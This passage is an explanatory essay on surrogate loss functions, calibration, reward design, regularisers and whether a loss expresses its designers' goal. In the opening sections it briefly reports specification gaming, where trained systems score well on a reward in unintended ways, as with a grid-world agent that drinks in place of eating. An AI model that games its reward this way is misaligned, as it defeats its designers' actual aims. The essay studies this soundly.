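# Surrogate losses, specification gaming and whose goal a loss function expresses

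## What would make a loss function someone's goal?

A loss function is a formula that scores the output of a machine-learning system, with a higher number for a worse output. Engineers train the system by adjusting it to lower that number. Some methods use a reward instead, where higher is better, but a reward is equivalent to a loss with the sign flipped. When the thing engineers care about is hard to minimise directly, they often train on a substitute that they do not value for its own sake, called a surrogate loss. Trained systems also sometimes score well on the formula in ways that nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. People often describe the loss function as the goal that designers have given a machine, and both facts make that description doubtful. If the designers did not want what the formula measures, it is unclear whose goal it is, or whether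 it is a goal at all.

### A spam filter

Suppose a spam filter reads each email and outputs a number p, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the *Introduction* to the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares to knobs. The engineers collect emails that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. The loss is −log p for each spam email and −log(1 − p) for each legitimate one, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The written loss, meaning the formula that the engineers code into training, is the average of these losses over all the labelled emails.

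The usual way to lower it is gradient descent. For each parameter θ, the training program computes how the loss L would change if θ moved by a tiny amount, and then moves θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η is a small step size. After many thousands of such steps the filter usually sorts mail well.

People who run a mail service judge a filter by how many messages it sorts wrongly among those it did not see in training, not by its average −log p. This count, the task loss, can rank filters differently from the written loss. Suppose filter A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on each of ten test messages, while filter B gives the right answer 0.99 on nine of them and 0.4 on the tenth. With a cut-off at one half, A makes no mistakes and B makes one. But A's average loss is about 0.67 and B's is about 0.10, so an engineer who went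 by the written loss would pick B.

Some mistakes matter more to the designers than others, since losing a job offer is worse than finding an advert in the inbox, so a plain count of mistakes does not quite capture what they want. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a mushroom that a classifier is 80% sure is not a death cap. A sensible person would still not eat it. If the designers think that hiding a real message is twenty times as bad as letting a spam message through, they should weight it twenty times as heavily, and the filter should hide a message only when p is above 20/21, or about 0.95. But even a weighted count is only a measurement. The designers' goal, the result they build the filter to achieve, is something like people getting through their mail without sorting through spam or missing anything important.

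### Final and instrumental, derived and original

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something a person wants only because it leads to something else. Someone saving for a house wants the savings instrumentally, and would happily skip the saving if the house came free. (A thing can be both. Plenty of people want to be fit for its own sake and also in order to live longer.)

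Goals also differ in where they come from. A thing has a derived goal only because its makers or users have goals. A thermostat, for example, "aims" at 20 degrees because somebody set the dial. An original goal does not depend on anyone else's goals, and living things are the usual candidates for having one. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), contrasts animals, whose goals include survival and reproduction, with AI systems, whose goals people set to solve their own problems. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a similar line for rewards. In AI the engineer supplies the reward function, whereas homeostatic theories of motivation trace an animal's rewards to its need to keep vital quantities, such as body temperature, within survivable bounds.

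Having a function is also different from having a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a heart can perform its function well or badly without being an agent, and lists spam filters among the trained systems that do not seem to be agents either. If that is right, low loss is not the spam filter's own goal, and anyone who calls it "the goal" should mean a person's goal or be speaking loosely. Butlin does count systems trained on rewards as agents, because they learn to pick actions for the sake of later rewards.

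### The view under challenge

The best-known statement of the idea that a loss function expresses its designer's goal comes from reinforcement learning. There a program, called the agent, receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to maximise the total. Designers can write the rule for the reward by hand. They can also, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes, train a second network to predict how a person would rate the agent's behaviour and use its predictions as the reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the reward "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They stress *what*, as opposed to *how*. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture pieces and still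 lose the game.

Behind the advice stands what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible courses of events. A reward r expresses a goal g if the two rank every pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same way:

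π₁ ≿_g π₂ if and only if π₁ ≿_r π₂

Bowling and colleagues prove that an ordinary step-by-step reward, with a suitable discount on later rewards, can reproduce a ranking of futures if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The fifth constrains how much a preference between two futures may shrink when the same event comes before both. They extend the result to the case that matters here, in which a designer has the preferences and a separate system does the learning. The result shows that a faithful reward exists for a designer whose preferences obey the axioms, but the reward in the code may not be faithful.

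The philosopher Boge gives a more guarded version in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, a paper accepted for a 2026 conference. Boge starts from the textbook account of how people put objectives into machines and concludes that we may think of such an objective as "specified by a loss function". On this view, the loss fixes the machine's objective, and Boge devotes most of the paper to the separate question of whether that objective matches what the scientists value.

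Sutton and Barto's maxim can be read as advice to designers or as a description of what designers do. The advice is hard to fault, and the fact that designers often ignore it doesn't refute it. But it does cast doubt on the description, that the loss or reward in a real training run expresses what its designers want. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that reward designers seldom follow the maxim, and that Sutton and Barto themselves add a bonus for exploration to the reward of one of their example agents.

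### Three questions for a designer

What people value shows in what they do, and three questions about a designer's conduct are enough to bring out most of it.

The spam filter's designer judges success by the number of mistakes rather than by the loss, and this is the general practice. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), describes engineers who care about a performance measure P and reduce a different cost J "in the hope that doing so will improve P". The chapter contrasts this with pure optimisation, where making J small is a goal in itself. Even when P and J have the same formula, a gap remains, because training lowers the loss on the examples at hand and the engineers want good results on new ones. For this reason, Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimisation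 and deep learning "fundamentally different".

One test is whether the designer would swap the loss for another that gave better results. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The designer can give the agent a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, or give it −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, with later penalties discounted. Either way, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible, and it would be odd for a designer who wants a balanced pole to care which formula is in the code. In practice, designers swap rewards all the time. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines its subject as replacing an original reward, often one that arrives too rarely to learn from, with a new one that makes learning faster. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent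 reward by trial and error.

The same researchers ran an experiment that bears on this question more directly than the survey does. They placed an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, where it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The true measure of success was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. They trained agents on thousands of different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on that measure. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings and ranked the rewards again, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. So a designer who wants the agent fed may have good reason to change the reward after changing the learning rate, even though the designer still wants the same thing, and this makes it hard to see the reward as a statement of what the designer wants.

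One test of whether a loss function is the designer's goal is which the designer prioritizes when the loss and the outcome conflict. Engineers usually hold back some labelled examples, watch the error on them during training, and stop when that error no longer improves, a practice called early stopping. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* notes that the surrogate loss often still has large derivatives at that point, so engineers often stop when they could still lower the loss.

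All three questions test only whether someone values a thing for its own sake. The person saving for a house would give the same answers about money as the engineer gives about loss, but does want the money. The questions also distinguish a reward from the event that triggers it. A chess programmer may well want the program to win without caring about the +1 it receives for each win.

### The argument

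With these distinctions in place, the case against the view runs as follows.

1. Designers often train on a loss or reward that they do not value for its own sake.
2. A system can reach a low loss, or a high reward, and still produce results that its designers did not want.
3. So lowering the written loss is not the designers' goal.
4. So if lowering it is a goal at all, it is either the goal of something other than the designers, or theirs only in some weaker sense.

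The evidence for premise 1 comes from ordinary engineering: the theory of surrogate losses, the extra terms engineers add to steer training, and the trial-and-error habits that Booth and colleagues recorded. Boge offers another example, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its loss mostly measures geometric error, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions of atoms. Nothing in the loss promotes an understanding of how proteins fold, which Boge takes to be the field's ultimate goal. Boge calls this mismatch conscious misalignment. The example supports premise 1 less strongly than the spam filter does, because the people who built AlphaFold2 may have wanted only accurate structures. Boge accepts that the loss would fit a narrower research aim well.

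Premise 2 rests on cases of specification gaming and on simpler mistakes in writing the formula. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the food-and-water world, and 53% of them wrote rewards whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. Many had scored each situation by how good it seemed, forgetting that the algorithm adds up the scores. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but over 200 steps an agent that stays by the water and drinks collects more than one that keeps walking over to eat.

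Boge gives an example from physics in which researchers trained networks to reconstruct images of particle jets, hoping that badly reconstructed images would point to unknown phenomena. Early results looked promising, but when Finke and colleagues swapped the normal and anomalous data, the network could no longer detect anomalies. The squared-error loss had favoured getting bright pixels right, so the network had learned something closer to an image's complexity than to its strangeness.

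Step 3 depends on both premises. Without premise 1, someone could argue that designers whose system games its reward got what they wanted and regretted it, as King Midas did when everything he touched turned to gold. Under premise 1, that argument fails because the designers never valued the formula in the first place. Without premise 2, premise 1 would still be true but would matter little, since people could treat a loss as the goal without harm if it always led to the desired result.

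Step 3 also needs "goal" to mean final goal. If "goal" includes things wanted as a means, the step does not follow, because designers may want low loss as a means, which step 4 allows. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers another version of the weaker sense. It treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which a machine should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. On this account, the formula is evidence of a goal, but it can be misleading.

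The answer matters for views on which a machine's goals come wholly from its makers, such as the one Popa defends. Popa argues that even when an AI system sets goals for itself, these serve higher-level goals that people set through the design, so responsibility for what the system does lies with people. Popa's example is an app that monitors mental health and, when unsure, overestimates the risk of self-harm. It errs on that side because the designers want people to seek help. Suppose instead that the app has reached a low loss by flagging nearly everyone, so that users learn to ignore it and fewer of them seek help. The written loss, rather than the designers' goal, explains this flagging. The designers may still be responsible, as a builder is for a bridge that falls down. But if the app has a goal here, the fact that they wrote the formula does not show that the goal came from them, unless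 the formula was their goal too, because people cause many things that they never set as goals.

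## Why do engineers minimise a loss they do not care about?

Engineers minimise a substitute loss mostly because they cannot minimise the measure they care about in any reasonable time. For a filter that sorts mail into two piles, the natural measure of failure is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Its sum over a set of emails is the number of errors.

To write this as a formula, let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let the filter give each email x a score f(x), where a positive score means spam. The product m = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. (A score of exactly zero counts as an error here.)

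### Why not just count errors?

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the error count doesn't have one. Suppose the filter has put a legitimate message in the spam folder with a score of 0.5, and a small change to one parameter would lower the score to 0.4999. The message would still be in the spam folder, and the number of errors would be the same. So the derivative is zero and the parameter stays where it is. The only exceptions are settings that put some message exactly on the cut-off, where the count jumps and has no derivative. He and Little (2023) observe in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that the gradients of the error count are zero everywhere they exist.

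An engineer could search for the best setting without gradients, but this search is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input's features with a threshold. This means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

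Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues proved a particularly strong version in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010). Suppose a rule such as "it mentions a prize, contains a link and comes from a stranger" correctly classifies 99% of a set of emails as spam or not spam. A linear classifier can express any rule of this form, so some linear classifier also gets 99% right. But it is NP-hard to find one that gets even 51% right, although at least one of two trivial strategies, calling everything spam or calling nothing spam, gets at least 50%.

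This result concerns worst cases, and real mail may be much easier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) also points out that the NP-hardness results cover only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. The evidence that the problem is hard for other algorithms rests on further assumptions, some of them from cryptography.

On small problems, exact minimisation is possible. He and Little give an algorithm that finds the linear classifier with the fewest training errors in time that grows as N^(D+1), for N examples with D features each. With 150 examples and 3 features, it takes at most 1.2 seconds. With 20 features, N^(D+1) exceeds 10^45, and a spam filter may use thousands of features. On most of the datasets they tried, the algorithm beat the standard substitutes on new data. According to *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020), earlier attempts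 to minimise errors directly had lower test accuracy on real data than the substitutes.

### Three substitutes

The usual way out is to replace the sudden jump in the 0-1 loss with something that has a slope. Three common choices are:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use;
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which logistic regression uses;
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), which the AdaBoost algorithm uses.

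The spam filter's −log p is the logistic loss in different notation. If the filter turns its score f into a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), then −log p for a spam email is log(1 + e^(−f)). Engineers who train neural networks usually call this loss cross-entropy.

All three are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. Any local minimum of a convex function is therefore its lowest value. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the average loss is also convex in the weights, and gradient descent with suitable steps can get as close to the minimum as the engineer likes. Neural networks lose this guarantee because their scores depend on the parameters in a more complicated way, but gradient descent still has a slope to follow. Each of these losses falls slightly when the misfiled message moves from 0.5 to 0.4999.

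The loss values mean little to someone who runs a mail service. A message with a margin of 0.5 has a hinge loss of 0.5, even though the filter has put it in the right folder. The exponential loss is about 2.7 for a message with a margin of −1 and about 148 for one with a margin of −5, even though each is one misfiled message.

### Calibration

It is not obvious that lowering a surrogate loss should reduce errors. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) looked at one input at a time to work out when it does.

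Suppose that 70% of the emails with certain features x are spam, and that nothing else the filter can see distinguishes them from the rest. The best it can do is to call them all spam and be wrong 30% of the time. If it gives them the score s, the margin is s for the spam and −s for the legitimate ones, so the average of a surrogate loss φ is

C(s) = 0.7·φ(s) + 0.3·φ(−s)

The surrogate is calibrated if, for every share of spam except one half, its lowest average loss over all scores is strictly below its lowest average loss over scores on the wrong side. One half is excluded because both answers are then equally good. For a share of 70%, the wrong side is s ≤ 0, and the three losses compare as follows.

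| Loss | Best score | Average loss there | Lowest average with s ≤ 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

In each case the best score is positive, so a filter that minimises the surrogate calls these emails spam, as it should.

Nobody has to repeat this for every loss and every share. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex surrogate is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. It is easy to see why that is enough. The slope of C at s = 0 is

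0.7·φ′(0) − 0.3·φ′(0) = 0.4·φ′(0)

which is negative if φ′(0) is. So C is still falling as s passes zero from left to right. Since C is convex, it must be higher everywhere to the left of zero, and its lowest values lie to the right. For a general share η of spam, the factor 0.4 becomes 2η − 1, which is positive whenever spam is the likelier answer and negative whenever it is not.

Bartlett and colleagues give an example that shows why the differentiability condition matters. Their loss is e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, and a designer might well think it a sensible way to be stricter about errors. But it has a kink at zero, and for any share of spam between one third and two thirds, C is lowest at s = 0. Training to the minimum would therefore leave the filter undecided about emails of which 60% are spam.

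Real training stops short of the minimum, so it also matters how many errors a nearly minimal surrogate loss allows. Let R(f) be the error rate of a predictor f and R* the lowest error rate that any predictor could have, and let R_φ(f) and R_φ* be the same for the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on the surrogate. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, so a filter whose average hinge loss is within 0.01 of the best possible has an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible. For the exponential loss ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same 0.01 allows up to 14 percentage points. The last column of the table shows where the difference comes from. Putting those emails on the wrong side raises the error rate by 0.4, and raises the hinge loss by at least as much, but it may raise the exponential loss by only 0.08.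 The logistic loss is in a similar position: *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) gives a bound of 4√r on the excess error when the excess logistic loss is r.

### Where calibration gives no protection

Bartlett and colleagues allow the predictor to be any measurable function of the input. A designer normally picks a family of predictors first, and even the best member of that family may get some inputs wrong.

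In a small example, each input is a single number x and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so training chooses only w. Three points at x = 1 have the label +1, and one point at x = 10 has the label −1. Any positive w misclassifies only the point at x = 10, while any negative w misclassifies the other three. A designer who wants few errors should therefore choose a positive w.

The total hinge loss is

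L(w) = 3·max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 10w)

At w = 0.1, the total hinge loss is 2.7 + 2 = 4.7, and the classifier makes one error. At w = −0.1, the total is 3.3 + 0 = 3.3, the lowest for any w, but the classifier makes three errors. Minimising the hinge loss therefore produces a classifier that is wrong on three of the four points.

Moving w changes the score at x = 10 ten times as fast as the score at x = 1, so the one far point outweighs the three near ones. Switching to another standard surrogate doesn't help. The slope of the total loss at w = 0 is 3φ′(0) − 10φ′(0) = −7φ′(0), which is positive because φ′(0) is negative for every calibrated convex surrogate. The total loss is therefore lowest at a negative w. For the logistic loss, the minimum is at about w = −0.16.

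This doesn't contradict the theorem. A predictor free to take any value could score +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 10, with no errors and no hinge loss. Even a straight line w·x + b could pass through both values. The classifier fails because nothing in its family is right at both x = 1 and x = 10, and minimising the surrogate leads to the opposite choice from minimising the number of errors.

An intercept doesn't always solve the problem, though. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show that for any convex surrogate there are data on which some linear classifier makes very few errors, while the one that minimises the surrogate misclassifies nearly every point. In their construction, all the points lie on a line. 99% of them are 0.01 from zero, with positive labels on the right and negative labels on the left,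 and the other 1% are at a distance of 1, with the labels reversed. The surrogate is lowest for a classifier that gets the 1% right and the 99% wrong.

Real data are rarely so unfavourable, and Ben-David and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error rate. It applies when the inputs have length at most 1 and some linear classifier gets all but a share ν of them right, with each of those at least a distance M from its boundary. If training limits the size of the weights to match M, the classifier with the lowest hinge loss makes errors on at most (1 + 1/M)·ν of the inputs. With ν = 1% and M = 0.1, that is 11%. No convex surrogate can guarantee less than about half of this bound, and the exponential loss does much worse when M is small, because it grows so quickly for points far on the wrong side.

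### Consistency within a family

These failures led theorists to ask for a property that takes the family, H, into account. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) defines a surrogate as H-consistent if, for every distribution of the data, any sequence of predictors in H whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest in H also has a task loss that approaches the lowest in H. The four points show that the hinge loss is not H-consistent for the sign of w·x.

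Zhang and Agarwal, in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020), give a less artificial example. They generated four-class data from a linear model and trained linear scores on them with a calibrated version of the logistic loss that handles one class at a time. The trained model was 88.6% accurate, although a perfect linear model existed. When they kept the loss but switched to piecewise linear scores with no more parameters, accuracy rose to 98.6%.

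A limit theorem tells an engineer nothing about a model that has stopped short of the limit, and more recent work looks for inequalities like the one with ψ, but for a given family. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral dissertation, derives many of these for linear models and simple neural networks. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, state the general form, which in the notation used here is

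R(h) − R*(H) + G ≤ Γ( R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + G_φ )

R*(H) is the lowest error rate within the family, R_φ*(H) is the lowest surrogate loss within it, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The extra terms G and G_φ, called minimizability gaps, are each the lowest average loss that a single member of the family can reach, minus the average loss if the best member were chosen separately for each input.

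The gaps matter a great deal in the four-point example. Some w classifies each point correctly when it is taken alone, so G is the error rate of the best single w, 0.25. In the same way, G_φ is 3.3/4 = 0.825 for the hinge loss. At w = −0.1, the left side of the inequality is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the right side is 0 + 0.825 = 0.825. The inequality holds, but it doesn't help the designer, whose classifier is wrong three times out of four. A bound of this kind is reassuring only when the surrogate's gap is small, which usually requires a family rich enough to do well on all inputs at once. Large neural networks are much closer to that than a single weight is, so calibration is a better guide to them than the toy example might suggest, provided that training gets near the minimum.

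The choice of surrogate still matters within this framework. Mao and colleagues proved in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) that for the usual smooth losses Γ grows like a square root near zero, so a small excess in the surrogate can still come with a sizeable excess in errors. The hinge loss has a linear Γ, but its corner makes it slower to optimise. Mohri and Zhong combine the advantages of both with a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and joins smooth curves outside that range. It has a linear bound and a slope at every point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it beat cross-entropy by 2.6% after the researchers corrupted some of the labels.

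### What the search for such theorems reveals

Whether a low hinge loss brings a low error rate matters only to people who want a low error rate and use the hinge loss to get it. Someone who wanted a low hinge loss for its own sake would have no reason to ask. Theorists describe their work in similar terms. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, describe minimising a convex surrogate "as a means to minimize the true risk", and *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) calls the excess error rate the quantity "of ultimate interest".

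The theorems also run in only one direction. A classifier with the lowest possible error rate can still have a very high surrogate loss, and the definition of calibration allows this. For the emails that are 70% spam, every positive score gives the same error rate, but a score of 100 has an average hinge loss of 30.3, against a minimum of 0.6. If theorists valued both quantities, they should also want a guarantee that a low error rate brings a low surrogate loss.

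This is good evidence about a field of research and weaker evidence about any one person in it. A mathematician can prove a theorem relating two functions without caring about either. Engineers were also using support vector machines and AdaBoost in the 1990s, years before the general theory of calibration, so they can't have been relying on it. But they were already judging those methods by their errors, and the theory later explained why a practice that seemed to work did work.

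A designer who treats the loss as a means should also be ready to change it when another part of the system changes. *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) considers sensors that can send only a few bits each to a central classifier, so the designer must learn how to compress the readings as well as classify them. If the compression is fixed, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses all lead to the lowest possible error rate as the amount of training data grows. If training must also choose the compression, only the hinge loss of the three keeps that guarantee. The designer still wants as few errors as possible, but now has a reason to switch from the logistic loss to the hinge loss.

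### Designers who want the probabilities

Some designers do seem to want what the surrogate measures. For the emails with a 70% chance of being spam, the logistic loss is lowest at s = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which converts to a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that minimised the logistic loss over all possible predictors would give the right probability for every input. Forecasters also call probabilities "calibrated" when they match observed frequencies, but this is different from the calibration of a surrogate. Minimising the hinge loss doesn't give these probabilities, because the best score is 1 whether the chance of spam is 51% or 99%.

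A doctor deciding whether to order a test may need a probability more than a yes or no, because the sensible cut-off varies from patient to patient. Logistic regression can also be justified without counting errors. As Bartlett and colleagues note, its loss is the negative log-likelihood, so minimising it selects the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which may be exactly what a statistician wants. Someone who needs probabilities should compare the two filters from the earlier example by their cross-entropy, on which B does better, rather than by their errors, on which A does better.

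Whether a loss is a surrogate depends on what its user wants. A designer who wants fewer errors uses the logistic loss as a stand-in for the error rate, but for one who wants good probabilities, it is close to the real measure of success. This limits but does not refute the argument's first premise, that designers often train on a loss they do not value for its own sake.

Even the forecaster may not care about the logistic loss in particular. The exponential loss is lowest at half the score that minimises the logistic loss, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) converts that score to the same probability, 0.7. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, either loss would give the forecaster the same probabilities. The two losses treat imperfect predictions differently, and a forecaster may have good reasons to prefer one, but still wants the probabilities. The objection is stronger for someone building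 a program to compress files. Apart from rounding, −log₂ p is the number of bits needed to store a symbol to which the model gave probability p, so the average loss is the compressed file's size in bits per symbol. That designer does care about what the loss measures, although presumably because smaller files are cheaper to store.

The error count is open to the same doubt as the surrogates. Researchers found that image classifiers with few errors on ordinary test photographs could fail when someone changed a picture imperceptibly, and that a small sticker might be enough to make a network misread a traffic sign. Many of them responded by changing the task loss. The adversarial 0-1 loss, which Awasthi and colleagues study, counts an input as an error if the classifier gets it wrong or gets any input within a distance γ of it wrong:

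loss = 1 if y·f(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise

The old surrogates lost their guarantees as a result. Awasthi and colleagues prove that convex losses are not calibrated for the new task loss with several common families of predictors, and that without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for it. People who wanted cars to read traffic signs had always wanted them to read signs with stickers on them too, and the ordinary error count was a proxy for that goal.

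The spam filter's designers are in the same position. Mathematicians can prove, under stated assumptions, that a low hinge loss leads to few errors, because both can be written as formulas. Nobody has a formula for people getting through their mail without missing anything important, so the designers have to observe the filter's users to find out whether fewer errors lead to that.

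## What do regularisers, shaped rewards and other added terms say about what designers want?

The loss in a real training program usually adds other terms to the surrogate for the error count. In the spam filter, the engineers might minimise the average of −log p plus a small penalty on large parameters. Nobody who runs a mail service cares how large the filter's parameters are, so the penalty looks like more evidence that designers often train on a loss they do not value for its own sake. But some added terms may reflect something the designers believe or want.

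### Weight decay

The penalty on large parameters is the commonest regulariser, a term that engineers add to a loss to change how training behaves. If w stands for the filter's weights (most of its parameters), the written loss becomes

L(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds λw to the gradient, so a step of gradient descent becomes

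w_new = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·∇L(w)

Each step shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, which is why engineers call this weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that has no effect on L falls to about 37% of its starting value in 10,000 steps. The textbook reason is that a model with small weights is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Engineers train most large networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well. Take two weights that both equal 1, with typical gradients of 10 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty moves the first by about 0.01η and the second by about 0.1η. Their alternative, AdamW, takes the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights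 directly:

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when an optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, no penalty of the form (λ/2)‖w‖² reproduces these steps. In their image-classification experiments, AdamW cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty in the loss. AdamW is now standard for language models, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ.

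The written loss of a model trained with AdamW does not show that its designers used weight decay. Xie and Li (2024) note in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that it is unclear whether AdamW minimises any loss with a penalty in it. They prove that if AdamW converges when each step uses all the training data, and its settings meet some mild conditions, it ends at a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum of L with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Mathematically, then, weight decay in AdamW acts as a constraint, but an engineer who sets λ to 0.1 is unlikely to be doing so to keep every weight between −10 and 10.

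### Is weight decay a belief?

There is a more respectable reading. Suppose that before seeing any data the designer thinks each weight is probably near zero, and expresses this as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after N labelled examples are those that minimise

N·L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

where L is the average of −log p. Dividing by N gives the penalised loss with λ = 1/(Nσ²). On this reading the penalty states a prior belief. AdamW has a Bayesian version too. Loshchilov and Hutter report a theory by Aitchison in which the best value of each weight drifts as the other weights change, and decoupled decay expresses an expectation that it drifts towards zero.

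This may be exactly right for a statistician with a small model and real knowledge of its parameters, but it fits the training of large networks less well. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates. Some runs ended with the same cross-entropy and the same weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but with different test errors. If the penalty worked by favouring weights that the designer rightly thought more probable, the penalised losses should have differed too. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in deep learning and helps by changing the course of training. In language models, they found that it lowered even the training loss and kept training stable in a low-precision number format.

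Many networks also rescale their internal signals at each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant hardly changes the output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) points out that weight decay can keep shrinking such weights without a comparable change in the function the network computes. In these networks the penalty barely distinguishes one function from another, so it can't express much of a belief about which emails are spam.

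Engineers mostly treat weight decay as a setting to keep if it helps. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens (word fragments) learned faster without it, while diffusion models trained on 96 passes through one billion tokens ended up better with it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger decay made language models gain more from later fine-tuning, and argue that engineers should not choose such settings by cross-entropy alone. Researchers still disagree about what weight decay does. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, find that it steadies training in several ways, whereas *Weight-norm Criticality* finds that stronger decay makes sudden jumps in the loss more frequent in transformers,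 the networks behind language models.

Even where the Bayesian reading is right, the penalty represents a belief rather than a goal. A designer can think the best weights are probably small without wanting small weights, just as a doctor can think a patient probably has flu without wanting the patient to have it.

### Stopping early, and stopping the loss from falling

Early stopping adds no term to the loss, but it can do the same job as a penalty. For a single weight with loss (w − 1)²/2, gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 reaches w = 0.65 after ten steps. An engineer who added (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.54 and trained to the end would also get 0.65. The two engineers coded different losses and got the same model, so it would be rash to read different goals into the two formulas. (With many weights the match is usually only approximate.)

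Flooding goes further. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, start from the fact that a large network can go on lowering its loss after it classifies every training example correctly, simply by becoming more confident, and may do worse on new examples as a result. They replace the loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. Above b the gradient is the usual one. Below b it points the other way, so each training step tries to *raise* L, which ends up hovering around b. The change takes one line of code.

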